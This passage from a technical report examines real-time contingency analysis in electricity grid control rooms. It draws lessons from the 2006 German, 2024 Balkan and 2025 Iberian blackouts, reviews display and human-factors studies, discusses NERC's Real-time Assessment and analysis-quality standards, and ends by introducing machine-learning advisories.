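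The operators had time to check. RWE ran a contingency analysis of its own grid at 21:30, before E.ON Netz switched off the first circuit at 21:38. The result was reassuring, but the analysis did not include contingencies inside E.ON Netz's grid. The investigators later simulated those contingencies and found that losing either of two other lines would have overloaded the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line between the two companies and tripped it immediately. The grid stayed in this condition for about half an hour.

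A calculation using E.ON Netz's own limits might still have understated the danger. E.ON Netz's relay at Landesbergen would trip the line at 3,000 amperes, and the company's rules tolerated up to 2,550 amperes for an hour, but RWE's relay at the other end would trip at 2,100 amperes. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know RWE's setting. RWE said it had supplied the setting, most recently in 2003. It also told E.ON Netz about its relay settings by phone that evening.

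Soon after 22:00 the flow on the line began to rise, mainly because of the usual changes in power exchanges at that hour. At 22:08 RWE called to ask for urgent action. E.ON Netz's dispatchers estimated that connecting two busbars at Landesbergen would reduce the current by about 80 amperes, and they connected them at 22:10 without simulating the effect. According to later simulations, the current instead rose by 67 amperes. The line tripped and the cascade began.

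UCTE blames the failure to maintain N-1 security before the busbar decision. It does not count the decision itself as a cause, because the grid was already insecure. It insists that only numerical simulation can check N-1 security. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) had listed the missing calculation as a root cause and noted that staff had not analysed how conditions might change over the following hours.

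Unlike most operators in the association, E.ON Netz did not run contingency analysis at regular intervals, and its control centre had no automatic tool for it. The dispatchers trusted their own judgement in the absence of a calculation, and the investigators do not describe anyone disbelieving a calculated result. The dispatchers had good reason for some confidence, since the same switching had gone well before, but they could not tell from that how close the flows that evening were to RWE's relay setting.

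### The Balkans in 2024 and Iberia in 2025

Calculations run before the blackout of 21 June 2024 in the western Balkans did not reveal the danger. According to *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025), an expert panel's report for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, a 400-kilovolt line in Montenegro tripped at 12:09 after a short circuit to vegetation. A second line, between Albania and Greece, tripped the same way about 12 minutes later. Voltage then collapsed in Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro and part of Croatia.

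After the first trip, the grid could not withstand the second. The four national operators ran automatic contingency analysis every one to 15 minutes, but no run showed this. Their live models covered too little of the neighbouring grids, and some operators tested only contingencies on their own equipment.

All four companies told the panel that their most accurate model for contingency analysis was the day-ahead forecast, because it included much more of their neighbours' grids. This is unusually direct evidence of a preference for an offline study over a real-time tool, but it comes from the companies after the event, not from dispatchers on shift. Staff prepared the forecast the evening before and checked it in the morning. It showed no critical contingency, but it modelled the grid with the Montenegrin line still in service. A specialist could rerun the study by hand on request, but this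 took up to an hour, about five times as long as the operators had.

The panel also found that the operators misjudged the voltages based on experience. Voltages in the region are usually too high, so when they fell below 420 kilovolts that day, they looked normal or even better than usual. The operators had no real-time tool to show how close the grid was to voltage collapse.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was a different kind of failure, in which rising voltage led generators to disconnect, and their disconnection raised the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a set of briefing slides on the expert panel's final report, lists many contributing factors, but they do not include a judgement of N-1 security made without calculation.

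The slides illustrate two limits of written procedures. First, a procedure can have side effects. Earlier that day, the French and Spanish operators had followed a joint protocol that successfully damped oscillations on the grid but also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. Second, manual action can be too slow. Spanish operators had to switch shunt reactors, which lower voltage, by hand, and at 12:32 about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. The first major loss of generation came at 12:32:57, and 24 seconds later Spain had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco, which was too little time for any operator to look up and carry out an instruction.

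### When falling back is sound

Offline work has advantages over RTCA. Engineers can spend hours on a doubtful case, question a strange result and correct the model before anyone relies on it. They also calculate the stability limits that RTCA uses as fixed inputs. Anderson and colleagues explain that the limits protecting against wide-area instability come from planning studies of voltage and angle stability under many conditions, so a control room depends on offline studies even when its real-time tools work perfectly.

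Operators can also use a chart or guide when the state estimator fails. The operator in the invented city needs only two SCADA readings and can find the answer in seconds. This matters because North American utilities must still complete their half-hourly assessment when the estimator is down.

Faster answers would have helped in Germany too. At 22:08 the dispatchers had no time for a new study, but E.ON Netz had known about the line outage for weeks. Its engineers could have simulated the likely remedies in advance and listed the effect of each. Such a list might have shown that connecting the busbars would raise the current. E.ON Netz's mistake was acting without any study of the conditions it faced, so the incident is not evidence against advance studies.

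Whether a particular study is safe to use depends on how well it fits the present grid:

| What to check | Falling back is sound if | It hides the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | The lines and generators assumed in the study are in service | One of them is out and nobody has redrawn the limit |
| Flows | Transfers and load are within the range studied | They have moved outside it, for example because the work now starts at another hour |
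| Contingencies | The study includes losses on neighbouring systems that matter locally | It stops at the utility's border |
| Limits | They reflect the relay settings at both ends of a line | They reflect only one owner's settings |
| Response | Operators can finish it before relays act | It needs minutes and the relays allow seconds |

Operators can check the first two rows themselves if the guide's assumptions are on the same page as its limits. They cannot easily check the other rows during a shift, so engineers have to check those when they write the guide.

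Offline substitutes usually work best when the estimator has failed but the grid has not changed. If the next-day study included all of today's outages and the reliability coordinator's RTCA still covers the area, an operator can reasonably work from the study until the estimator returns, and can check it against the coordinator's results.

An unplanned loss of equipment is much more dangerous than a planned outage. A standard N-1 study does not test a second loss after the first. Testing every pair of 100 lines would take 4,950 cases, and most guides cover only the pairs that engineers thought likely. A manual study that takes an hour would also miss the 30-minute deadline for making the grid secure again. Unless a guide covers the new condition or the coordinator has a current result, it is safer to reduce the flows first and study the case afterwards.

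Operators may not notice when an offline study no longer matches system conditions. A failed RTCA run appears on the display, and a doubtful result can prompt a call to an engineer, but a nomogram looks the same whether or not its assumptions hold. It can easily seem more dependable than RTCA because it never fails to solve and produces no nuisance violations.

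## Presenting contingency results so that operators act

An operating guide pairs a contingency with a response, but RTCA displays usually show only the contingency, the affected equipment and the size of the violation, so operators must work out the response themselves.

### What an actionable result contains

A contingency result is actionable if an operator can decide from it whether to act, and how, without searching through other displays. That takes six pieces of information:

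| What the operator needs to know | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Which loss | Line A trips |
| Which limit | Line B's long-time emergency rating, 400 MVA |
| How far over | 448 MVA, or 112% |
| How long there is to respond | 30 minutes to remove the violation now, or 15 minutes to clear the overload if line A trips |
| What would fix it | Moving 150 MW of generation from station C to station D, which brings line B down to 388 MVA |
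| How far to believe it | Meters and estimates agree within 2% on both lines, and an engineer checked the rating in May |

The response time needs two figures because an operator who plans to act only after the loss must know how long the equipment will tolerate the resulting overload. Imperial Irrigation District misjudged that time in 2011.

Operators often have to look elsewhere for the information they need. Greitzer (2011), in *Overview Report*, describes interviews with senior dispatchers at an unnamed utility about losing equipment on a major transmission path. The dispatchers needed nine pieces of information to deal with one alarm for a path operating beyond its limit. Five were not available: how far the flow was over the limit, why the limit had been reduced, what the choices were, what effect each would have and how much time was left. Of the other four, only the limit was on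 the display they were already using.

The dispatchers estimated that studying the situation and choosing a response took 40–50% of the time they had to clear a violation. If they had 30 minutes, that would leave 15 to 18 minutes to carry it out. They wanted the software to estimate how much power to curtail and how far below the limit that would bring them.

They also complained that most displays showed more information than they needed. Printing all six items beside each of 50 violations would make that worse. A list could show the first three items for each violation and the rest when the operator opens an entry.

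The hardest item to supply is whether to believe the result. The quality indicators NERC suggests describe the whole run, so they help little in judging one overload on line B, and utilities may show them to support staff instead of operators. To judge that overload, an operator would need to know how well the estimate matches nearby meter readings, when someone last checked the line's rating, and whether the model includes every automatic scheme that would respond.

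### What each form of display makes easy

| Form | What it makes easy | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted table | Reading exact values and finding the largest | Where the equipment is and how the rows are related |
| Severity index | Choosing which contingency to study first | Why it ranks first |
| Map or colour contour | Seeing where violations are concentrated | Exact values, and symbols underneath the colour |
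| Grouping by cause | Seeing that one outage explains many rows | A second cause, or a row that needs a different remedy |
| Alarm | Noticing a new violation during other work | How it compares with the violations already listed |
| Suggested action | Getting from the problem to a remedy | The alternatives and the assumptions behind the choice |

A map has to leave out much of what a table contains. Sun and Overbye (2004), in *Visualizations for Power System Contingency Analysis Data*, point out that contingency results form a table, with a row for each outage and a column for each piece of monitored equipment. A coloured map can give each line only one colour, so it can show how badly other outages would overload that line or how badly losing that line would affect other equipment, but not both.

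Sun and Overbye's solution was a three-dimensional map with a cylinder on each line or generator whose loss would cause violations. The cylinder's height shows the number of violations, and its width and shade show the size of the worst violation. On a test network, 29 of 241 contingencies caused violations, and all 29 fitted on one screen. To draw attention to the worst cases, one version made cylinders transparent if the largest overload was below 150%. The 139% overload that Imperial Irrigation District's operator missed would therefore have appeared faintly. Sun and Overbye noted that designers could choose other thresholds and that the displays still needed testing on users.

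Alarms can overwhelm operators when many limits are broken at once. In July 1999, the loss of one 85-megawatt generator on the Delmarva Peninsula, in the eastern United States, produced about 85 low-voltage alarms within two minutes. The low voltages were real, but an operator could not have read all the alarms in time. A map would have shown the affected area much sooner.

### Two indices, two orders

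A severity index reduces each contingency to one number so that software can rank them. Suppose losing line A would load one other line to 130% of its limit, while losing line B would load four lines to 106% each. One family of indices adds up the overloads as

S = Σ (flow / limit)ᵖ

counting only overloaded equipment. The exponent *p* sets how much weight large overloads get:

| Exponent | Loss of line A | Loss of line B | Ranked first |
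|---|---|---|---|
| 0, which counts the violations | 1 | 4 | B |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.5 | B |
| 10 | 13.8 | 7.2 | A |

The ranking changes at an exponent of about 6.8. An operator who sees only the ranking would not know that it depends on the exponent.

Either order could be right. If relays disconnect a line at 127%, losing line A would cause a second trip almost at once, whereas the four lines at 106% might stay in service for an hour. But if clearing four overloads takes much longer than clearing one, the operator may need to start with B. The index also leaves out how likely each loss is, which could matter more than either score if, for example, a wildfire is approaching line B.

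Ranking by severity can also move errors to the top. Operators work to remove large overloads, so the real ones on the list may be mostly small. But a wrong rating or impedance can produce a false overload of any size, which can stay on the list for weeks. If a list has eight real violations between 101% and 110% and two false ones at 125% and 160%, it is 80% accurate, but its first two entries are wrong. An operator who judges the program by those entries would have good reason to stop reading the list.

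### Finding a problem and fixing it

Three experiments at the University of Illinois compared displays by testing them on engineering students. After each simulated loss of equipment, the computer beeped until the students clicked on the violations, or on the worst one. They then corrected the problem by switching in capacitors, which raise voltage, or by changing generator output.

The first study, *Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations* (Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues), used a 30-bus network. *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations* (Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2003) used 118 buses, and *Human Factors Aspects of Three-Dimensional Visualization of Power System Information* (Wiegmann, Overbye and colleagues, 2006) used 67.

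| Network and problem | Students | Displays compared | Quickest for acknowledging | Quickest for correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses, low voltage | 30 | Table; network diagram; diagram with colour contours | Table, by less than a second | Both diagrams; the table took almost three times as long |
| 118 buses, low voltage | 43 | Diagram with numbers, contours or both | Contours alone | Numbers alone |
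| 67 buses, overloads | 52 | Generator capacity as numbers, flat bars or 3D cylinders | No difference | Cylinders (14.8 seconds, against 18.8 for bars and 20.7 for numbers) |

In the first experiment, students had to find the capacitor closest to where the voltage was low. Those with the table had the diagram only on paper, so they had to match the table to the diagram. Contours had no measurable benefit on such a small network.

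On the larger network, students who saw only contours found the lowest voltage in less than half the time of students who saw only numbers. But the contours covered some of the capacitors, which slowed the correction. Even when no capacitor was covered, students with numbers made the correction faster, perhaps because contours took a quarter of a second longer to redraw. Showing both numbers and contours did not combine their advantages.

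The cylinders in the third experiment showed each generator's spare capacity, so they mainly helped students choose what to adjust. Students who used them also made fewer attempts to increase the output of a generator already at its maximum. They did not report a lower workload.

A control room may therefore need one display for finding violations and another for fixing them. But the experiments provide little evidence about trust, because every violation was real and already present, and the students saw immediately whether their correction had worked.

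### PNNL's test with working operators

*Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (Greitzer, Dauenhauer et al., 2009) describes PNNL's August 2009 test of its Graphical Contingency Analysis tool, which draws the overloads from each contingency on a map of the grid. Seven people from three utilities in Washington State took part, most of them system operators. One group used the map and the other used a table of contingencies. Each participant worked alone on a grid simulator and explained their thinking aloud.

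Two lines were already out of service when the scenario began. The most harmful contingency was the loss of the double-circuit Farlie–Grange line, which would load the Baker–Amus line to 170% of its limit. The participants had to recognise the danger and make the grid more secure before anything else failed.

Two reviewers from utilities watched the screen recordings, read the interviews that followed, and rated each participant on four measures. The median ratings were lower for the group with the map on all four. The *p*-values, which give the probability of a difference at least this large if the display had no effect, were:

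| Measure | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the situation | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Finding the relevant cues | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Explaining the problem | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Choosing and taking action | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.17 | 1.00 |

The first reviewer's ratings for recognising the situation favoured the table, and this was the one result that Greitzer and colleagues counted as significant, at the 10% level. With eight comparisons at that level, chance alone would produce 0.8 such results on average. The reviewers' ratings also agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

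The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. With seven people split into groups of four and three, even if everyone in one group had outperformed everyone in the other, an exact rank test without ties would have given a *p*-value of 2/35, or 0.057, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The researchers also blamed the participants' lack of training, since some had never used contingency analysis, and their habit of waiting for an instructor to introduce a fault.

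Operators may recognize a dangerous contingency and still fail to secure the system against it. One participant, who had the map, correctly identified Farlie–Grange as the worst contingency and spent most of the session on it, cutting generation at Farlie, raising it at Doyle and importing 300 MW. But losing Farlie–Grange would still have loaded Baker–Amus to 150%, and the changes created a new overload of about 130% on another line. The participant had avoided starting gas turbines because, in real control rooms, operators "always got questioned" for doing so.

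The other participant opened the table for a few seconds and closed it, later explaining that the results were hard to interpret. Worried about losing the Farlie generator, this participant started two other generating units and cut off some load. These actions made the grid more secure than anyone else's in the experiment, although the participant later thought the load shedding had been premature. The participant already knew the simulated grid, which probably helped more than either display could have.

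The participants liked seeing which lines would overload. They also wanted the display to show the direction of power flows, separate colours for overloads and voltage problems, and a ranked list of the five worst contingencies. The tool opened with every contingency selected, but they wanted it to start with present conditions. PNNL's *Changing the game in electric power operation* describes the tool as ranking contingencies from worst to best.

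### Suggested actions

According to Greitzer and colleagues, operators have to guess how much generation to move, rerun the analysis and adjust. The researchers wanted each rerun to take seconds and the software to rule out remedies that would worsen another contingency.

PNNL continued to develop the tool. In *Contingency Visualization for Real-Time Decision Support in Grid Operation*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had operators in a training class compare displays and concluded that the results supported their approach. In *Alleviating Contingency Violations through Visual Analytics and Suggested Actions*, Rice, Huang and colleagues (2013) added suggested remedies and illustrated them with a few examples. Operators' approval in a classroom is weak evidence that they would follow the suggestions on shift.

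A suggestion needs to show its effect on more than the violation it is meant to fix. In this invented case, two remedies would each move 100 MW:

| Remedy | Line X after losing A | Line Y after losing B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115% | 97% |
| Move generation from station 1 to station 2 | 96% | 104% |
| Move generation from station 1 to station 3 | 99% | 95% |

Software that checked only line X would recommend station 2, and following that recommendation would create a violation on line Y. An operator who saw only the recommendation would discover the violation at the next RTCA run, and might ignore the software's next recommendation.

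Suggestions also have to identify equipment by the names operators use. Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance for Power Grid Contingency Analysis*, found that a prototype identified equipment by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name, so operators would have had to translate each suggestion before using it. A conventional program that used bus numbers would create the same problem.

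*High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) proposes a tool that would calculate a risk index for each piece of equipment in near real time and show it on a map, along with critical contingencies and suggested actions. The tool would focus on combinations of failures, which operators find hardest to imagine. The paper's description of the operator's panel includes no measure of confidence in the results.

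### Whether a better display can restore credibility

A more prominent display helps when operators miss correct results, as at Imperial Irrigation District, but it does not make the results more accurate.

Suppose RTCA reports 100 separate violations in a 12-hour shift, of which 20 are real, and each takes two minutes to check. If operators seldom open the display, they might see ten of these, two real and eight false, and spend 20 minutes checking them. If a pop-up announces every violation, they see all 20 real ones but also 80 false ones, and checking all 100 takes three hours and 20 minutes. The share of real violations is still 20%, but operators who had barely noticed the program's errors would now see a false violation every nine minutes on average. On a busy shift, they would probably start dismissing the pop-ups unread.

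Showing confidence could avoid some of this. Imagine that the software marks a violation as doubtful when the estimator fits the nearby meters badly, and that this catches 60 of the 80 false violations but also four of the 20 real ones:

| Label | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mark | 16 | 20 | 44% |
| Doubtful | 4 | 60 | 6% |

Operators could check the unmarked violations first, which would take 72 minutes, and leave the marked ones to support staff. However, four real violations would then have to wait. Errors that do not affect the fit, such as a wrong rating, would also go unmarked, and operators might then trust the false results they produce more than they should.

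No published experiment appears to have tested such a label on contingency results with working operators. The closest evidence is a second experiment PNNL ran with the same seven people in 2009. It tested the Phasor State Estimator, a tool that warns operators about unreliable measurements. This time the group with the tool had higher median ratings on all four measures. One reviewer's ratings for recognising the situation and finding cues differed between the groups at the 10% level, but neither reviewer's ratings of overall performance differed significantly. The participants also had more practice by then. They found the tool useful for spotting bad data but wanted clearer alarm messages.

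A utility could test a new alarm by running it for a month without alerting operators, while support staff checked each violation that would have triggered it. If most of the violations were real, operators would probably benefit from hearing the alarm. If most came from model errors, the utility would do better to correct the model first.

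## What the Real-time Assessment rules require

In North America, NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, TOP-001-6, requires each transmission operator (TOP) to "ensure that a Real-time Assessment is performed at least once every 30 minutes". A companion standard, IRO-008, requires the same of each reliability coordinator (RC).

The word "ensure" allows a TOP to have another organisation do the assessments. NERC's compliance guidance, *Real-time Assessment* (2017), clarifies that the 30 minutes run from one assessment to the next. A utility that completed assessments at 10:01 and 10:59 would break the rule because they are 58 minutes apart, even though there is one in each half hour of the clock.

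Some emergencies develop in less than half an hour. On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had at most 27 minutes between the first line failure that made the grid insecure and the second failure. If assessments had run exactly every 30 minutes, starting at a random moment, there would have been a 10% chance of none falling within those 27 minutes. On average, operators would have had about 12 minutes' warning, or about 24 minutes if RTCA had run every five minutes and someone had read each result immediately.

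Completing the assessment fulfills the duty to assess. Under a separate requirement in TOP-001, the TOP must start its operating plan when monitoring or an assessment identifies that a system operating limit (SOL) has been exceeded. Because an assessment is more than RTCA's list of violations, operators have some room to reject a false RTCA result.

### An evaluation, with or without RTCA

NERC defines a Real-time Assessment as an evaluation of system conditions that uses real-time data to assess the present state of the grid and its state after possible contingencies. It must reflect applicable inputs, including load, generation, outages, power transfers, equipment ratings, and the condition of protection systems and remedial action schemes. Operators told Whitely and colleagues that several of these inputs were missing or wrong in their models.

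RTCA is one way to do the contingency part of a Real-time Assessment. In its 2017 guidance, NERC accepts that a small TOP may not need a network model. It could use line outage distribution factors, or compare live flows with limits from offline studies, as long as it updates the factors and limits when conditions change. The small utility that told interviewers it saw little use for network programs could therefore comply without buying them. Arizona Public Service's 2011 manual would probably not be enough today unless someone had checked it against that day's generator outages.

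The definition is less clear about whether a person has to take part. *Get Control of Yourself* (Ross and Hunter, 2020), a newsletter column from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, describes a person assessing what RTCA, the state estimator and other sources show. In their account, the assessment must therefore still take place when those programs are down. According to NERC's guidance, the main purpose is to give system operators situational awareness, which a result that no operator reads cannot do. However, TOP-001 accepts dated computer logs as evidence, and a program can produce those by itself.

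A 12-hour shift requires at least 24 assessments. At three minutes each, they would take an operator 72 minutes. A program that runs every five minutes would produce 144 log entries over the shift, whether or not anyone looked at the results.

Ross and Hunter advise utilities to document how they chose the data and contingencies for their assessments. One test they suggest for including a neighbour's equipment is a distribution factor of at least 5%. The Arizona line that tripped in 2011 would barely have passed this test, because each of Imperial Irrigation District's two Coachella Valley transformers picked up about 5.1% of its flow. A utility with a 6% threshold for each piece of equipment would have left out the line, even though its loss overloaded both transformers.

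### How NERC came to require functions instead of tools

The official inquiry into the 2003 blackout recommended that the industry evaluate its real-time tools and adopt better ones. NERC set up a task force on best practices for these tools, and in 2008 the task force called for standards requiring specific tools. The drafters who took up the work in 2009 chose instead to require that utilities be able to monitor and analyse their grids, while letting them decide which software to use.

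A rule that specifies functions rather than tools suits utilities of different sizes and does not tie them to one generation of software. It also lets a utility evaluate the grid by other means when a tool fails. A mandate for specific tools would have been easier to audit, and it would have covered Arizona Public Service, which had neither a working state estimator nor working real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) in 2011. But FirstEnergy already had both tools in 2003, and Imperial Irrigation District had working RTCA in 2011, so a mandate to install them would not have made their operators look at the results.

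The 2011 blackout was another reason to continue the unfinished project. Its investigators recommended that utilities make sure their real-time tools were "adequate, operational, and run frequently enough" to give operators the awareness they needed. NERC attached the reports on both blackouts and the 2008 task force's report to its petition for two new standards, TOP-010-1 for TOPs and IRO-018-1 for RCs. According to FERC's order, NERC said the standards would build on existing duties to monitor and assess the grid. FERC approved them in 2016. The current versions carry the suffix "(i)", which NERC (2016) introduced that November in a filing that revised their violation risk factors, the grades for how seriously a breach could affect the grid.

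### Criteria, indication and corrective action

TOP-010-1(i) and IRO-018-1(i) require each TOP and RC to have a written process for handling the quality of its assessments. The process must include criteria for judging the quality of the analysis, a way to indicate that quality, and actions to take when it is poor. Each organisation chooses its own criteria.

Suppose a utility decides that a state estimator solution is poor if the power entering and leaving any bus differs by more than 50 MW. A poor solution turns a box yellow on an engineer's screen. The engineer then has 15 minutes to find the cause before the control room switches to the RC's contingency results. This process covers all three parts, even though the operator's RTCA display doesn't change when the box turns yellow.

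The utility could legally leave the operator's display as it is. The same standards require organisations to show operators the quality of real-time data, for example by flagging a suspect meter reading, but let them choose whether to show the quality of the analysis. NERC explains in its 2019 guidance that this is because people other than system operators, such as operations support staff, sometimes monitor the analysis results.

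That is a good reason to give support staff the information, but a weaker reason to withhold it from operators. NERC also writes in the guidance that operators depend heavily on these tools, and that both operators and support staff must be able to recognise when a tool is producing wrong results. An operator might know that one meter is suspect but not that the whole solution has a high mismatch, and would then have to decide whether to believe a predicted overload without the best available evidence.

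Backup tools need quality criteria too. For an offline study, NERC suggests comparing the results with live data, comparing scheduled power transfers with the values in the solution, and verifying the network's connections, generator output and the status of automatic schemes. These checks would catch many of the outdated assumptions that make a nomogram unsafe.

One of the simplest criteria, the time since the last solution, would have helped at MISO in 2003. Its state estimator had last solved at 13:00, but staff did not discover until about 14:40 that it was no longer running automatically. An alarm set for 30 minutes without a solution would have sounded at 13:30, about 70 minutes earlier.

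### The rules in December 2026

The duty to assess every 30 minutes and the quality rules are not due to change soon. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation from NERC's regional body for Texas, lists the standards due to take effect from October 2026 to 2029. It includes no new version of TOP-001, IRO-008, TOP-010 or IRO-018, so the versions in force in August 2026 still apply in December 2026.

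More of the change concerns the data used in an assessment. A new version of TOP-003, which governs the data TOPs can require from others, took effect on 1 October 2026. NERC has requested approval of a further version and a matching standard for RCs (Federal Register, 2026). Both take effect in April 2029.

NERC had considered changing the definition of a Real-time Assessment. Gibfried, Skeath and Smith (2025), in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) Order No. 901*, proposed revising both the definition and TOP-001 to account for solar farms, batteries and other resources that connect through inverters. The revised definition would also have covered small resources on distribution networks, as would a proposal that a NERC working group shelved in 2024. This time NERC was responding to a FERC order, with a deadline of 4 November 2026 to file new standards.

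The project put a narrower package to a vote. According to Texas RE's *NERC Standards Review Forum (NSRF) Public Meeting Agenda* (2026), the industry approved revisions to TOP-003 by 89% and to FAC-011, the standard on how RCs set limits, by 98%. NERC's board was due to consider them in October. FAC-011 also governs which contingencies an assessment has to include. Gibfried and colleagues wanted these to include inverter-based plants tripping or briefly stopping production.

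Data centres can change a contingency's outcome just as much. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports that on 22 July 2026, data centres on the Dominion system reduced their demand by about 3.8 GW after a fault that protective equipment had cleared as expected. An RTCA run that simulated the fault but left demand unchanged would have predicted the wrong flows. A draft standard, CLO-002, would require large computing sites to supply the data that TOPs and RCs specify for their assessments, but control rooms would still have to put the data into their models. NERC proposes to register sites that have a demand above 50 MW and connect at above 100 kV.

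### Assessing the grid when the tools fail

The 30-minute duty continues during a tool failure. NERC's 2017 guidance describes alternate assessments for different failures:

| What has failed | Present conditions | Possible contingencies |
|---|---|---|
| The analysis tools, but not the data | SCADA displays and alarms | The RC's results, or an offline study that uses current data |
| Some data, but not the tools | The state estimator fills gaps, and staff or neighbours phone in readings | RTCA as usual |
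| Some data and the tools | SCADA where it still works, plus readings by phone | The RC's results, or an offline study that staff update by hand |
| All data and the tools | Staff at critical substations report readings | The RC's results, or an offline study brought as close as possible to current conditions |

An RC whose tools have failed can rely on a neighbouring RC or on its TOPs. The substitute must represent actual conditions, and the organisations must have agreed on the arrangement. TOP-001 also requires a TOP to notify its RC of any unplanned outage of its assessment tools that lasts 30 minutes or more.

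In 2021, after visiting nine RCs and TOPs, staff from FERC, NERC and its regional entities published a joint review of how well control rooms were prepared. FERC (2021) reports that operators were ready for limited failures because they had redundant systems and data sources. Preparing for rare failures that lasted more than two hours or involved a major loss of data required more work on alternative tools, data and analyses.

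According to the review, a control room should be able to justify its confidence in its tools. In their presentation on the review, Calhoun and Thiry go further than the standards by recommending procedures and metrics that let system operators measure how inaccurate data affects their results. They also ask how staff would recognise stale data and tell a data fault from a model fault, and when staff should stop relying on the state estimator.

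These are good questions for a utility to settle in advance, but the answers would not show whether its operators believed the results, because an operator might distrust an estimator that meets every criterion. Nine control rooms are also at most about 5% of the roughly 200 TOPs and RCs in North America.

Calhoun and Thiry recommend training on alternate assessments and setting a time for starting them, such as 10 or 15 minutes after a failure. Whether 15 minutes is soon enough depends on what counts as the last assessment. Suppose an operator reviews the results at 10:00, RTCA last solves at 10:20 and the next run fails at 10:25. With a 15-minute trigger, staff start the alternate assessment at 10:40. They have until 10:50 to finish if the 10:20 run counts as an assessment, but if only the operator's review counts, the deadline passed at 10:30.

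Calling the RC is usually faster than running a new study, but it works only if the RC can see the affected area. Calhoun and Thiry ask how a TOP would make sure the RC has the TOP's entire model and runs all of its contingencies, and what would happen if the data link between them failed. They also want each side to define "coordination". A TOP may think its call has transferred contingency monitoring to the RC, while the RC thinks it has only been notified.

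### Does required use lead to trust?

A mandate might eventually make operators trust RTCA. It is plausible, though not certain, that regular use would expose errors, that engineers would fix them, and that operators would come to believe the improved results.

The rules do not necessarily require anyone to use RTCA. A transmission operator that distrusts its own program can rely on its reliability coordinator or on distribution factors and still comply. This protects the grid when a tool is bad, but it also weakens the pressure to repair the tool. That pressure is strongest for a utility that has named its own RTCA as the normal way to carry out the assessment, since each failure then forces staff to find a substitute within half an hour.

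Regular use quickly exposes a program that has stopped, as MISO's had in 2003, but an error that leaves the program running is harder to notice. For example, the utility with half of its contingency lists disabled could have had a log with no missed runs.

Even repeated failures can leave a utility in compliance. At one run every five minutes, RTCA runs 105,120 times a year. If 1% of those runs fail, the effect on compliance depends on how the failures are spread:

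| Pattern of 1,051 failed runs | Longest gap between solutions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Each failure is isolated | 10 minutes | No breach, but operators see a failure about three times a day |
| All the failures are consecutive | Nearly 88 hours | About 175 assessments need another method |

An operator could reasonably lose patience with the program in the first row, even though the utility would never miss a deadline. The utility may catch the problem under the quality rules if its criteria include failed runs.

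The rules support repair more directly than any other step, because TOP-010 and IRO-018 require actions to address poor analysis. Ross and Hunter also recommend a documented process for finding the root cause of unsolved contingencies. But staff must find the fault before they can repair it. The northeastern utility whose estimator failed for 37 minutes knew it had a problem and never identified the cause. An organisation can also restore a solution without correcting the model, for example by deleting a measurement that conflicts with a wrong switch status.

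Reported failures of energy management systems fell after 2019. Required use may have led to repairs, but changes in reporting could also explain the fall.

The evidence that repairs increase operators' trust comes mainly from interviews by Whitely and colleagues, which preceded the 2016 approval of the quality rules. Interviewing operators at the same firms again would help show whether trust has grown, though other improvements since 2013 could also have increased it. Operators would also have to know about the repairs for their trust to grow. If an engineer corrects a rating overnight and tells nobody, an operator who learned to ignore that line may keep ignoring it.

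### When a run is logged but not read

Ross and Hunter write that organisations used to focus on producing a log to show that they had done an assessment every 30 minutes. They think how well an organisation performs the analysis matters more. They warn, "Simply running the studies isn't enough", and advise utilities to define what operators should review.

In 2011, a warning of a 139% loading went unread at Imperial Irrigation District for the 44 minutes before the Arizona line tripped. With assessments at most 30 minutes apart, at least one would have fallen within that time. The operator would have seen the warning if the assessment had included a review of the contingency results, but if a run log had been enough, the utility could have met its deadline without anyone opening the results page.

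Operators who don't read a result can miss a danger, and they can't report errors they haven't seen. The argument that use builds trust then fails, because operators may run the program for years without gaining any more reason to believe it.

Enforcement cases could help show how common this is, if the records list missed assessments separately from results that nobody read. Missed assessments are easier to detect because they leave a gap in the log. The Imperial Irrigation District settlement followed a blackout, and investigators then established which page the operator had not opened. An auditor sampling run logs from an uneventful month would not have that kind of evidence. Penalties may therefore make utilities more careful about keeping RTCA running than about getting operators to read its results.

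Display logs would provide better data. A utility could use them to count the half-hour periods in which a run succeeded and an operator opened the results. An operator may open a page without reading it, but a page that stays closed all shift is strong evidence that nobody read the results there.

A utility could also change what operators write down. An operator can tick "assessment complete" without knowing the result. Operators could instead enter the highest predicted loading, the equipment affected and whether they believed the figure, with a reason if they did not. An operator at Imperial Irrigation District would then have had to write down the predicted loading of 139%. This would add 24 short entries to a 12-hour shift, and some operators would copy the numbers without much thought. But engineers would get a list of doubtful results to investigate.

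## Whether machine-learning advisories would lose credibility the same way

A machine-learning advisory is a warning or recommended action that a trained model produces and an operator can accept or reject. Researchers have proposed such models for contingency analysis since the 1970s. Any good reasons operators had to doubt conventional contingency analysis might also apply to trained models.

### What advisories do and where control rooms use them

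| Task | What the operator receives |
|---|---|
| Rank contingencies | A short list of losses to simulate or study first |
| Predict violations | Estimated flows and voltages after a loss, without a full power flow solution |
| Recommend actions | A switching step or a change in generation that should remove a violation |
| Run studies through a language model | An answer to a plain-English question, for which the model calls conventional programs and summarises their results |

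Anderson and colleagues wrote in August 2024 that few if any machine-learning contingency tools had reached utility control rooms. They blamed the constantly changing network, which makes it hard to create valid training data. The machine-learning advisories now in service mostly support decisions that staff make hours or a day ahead.

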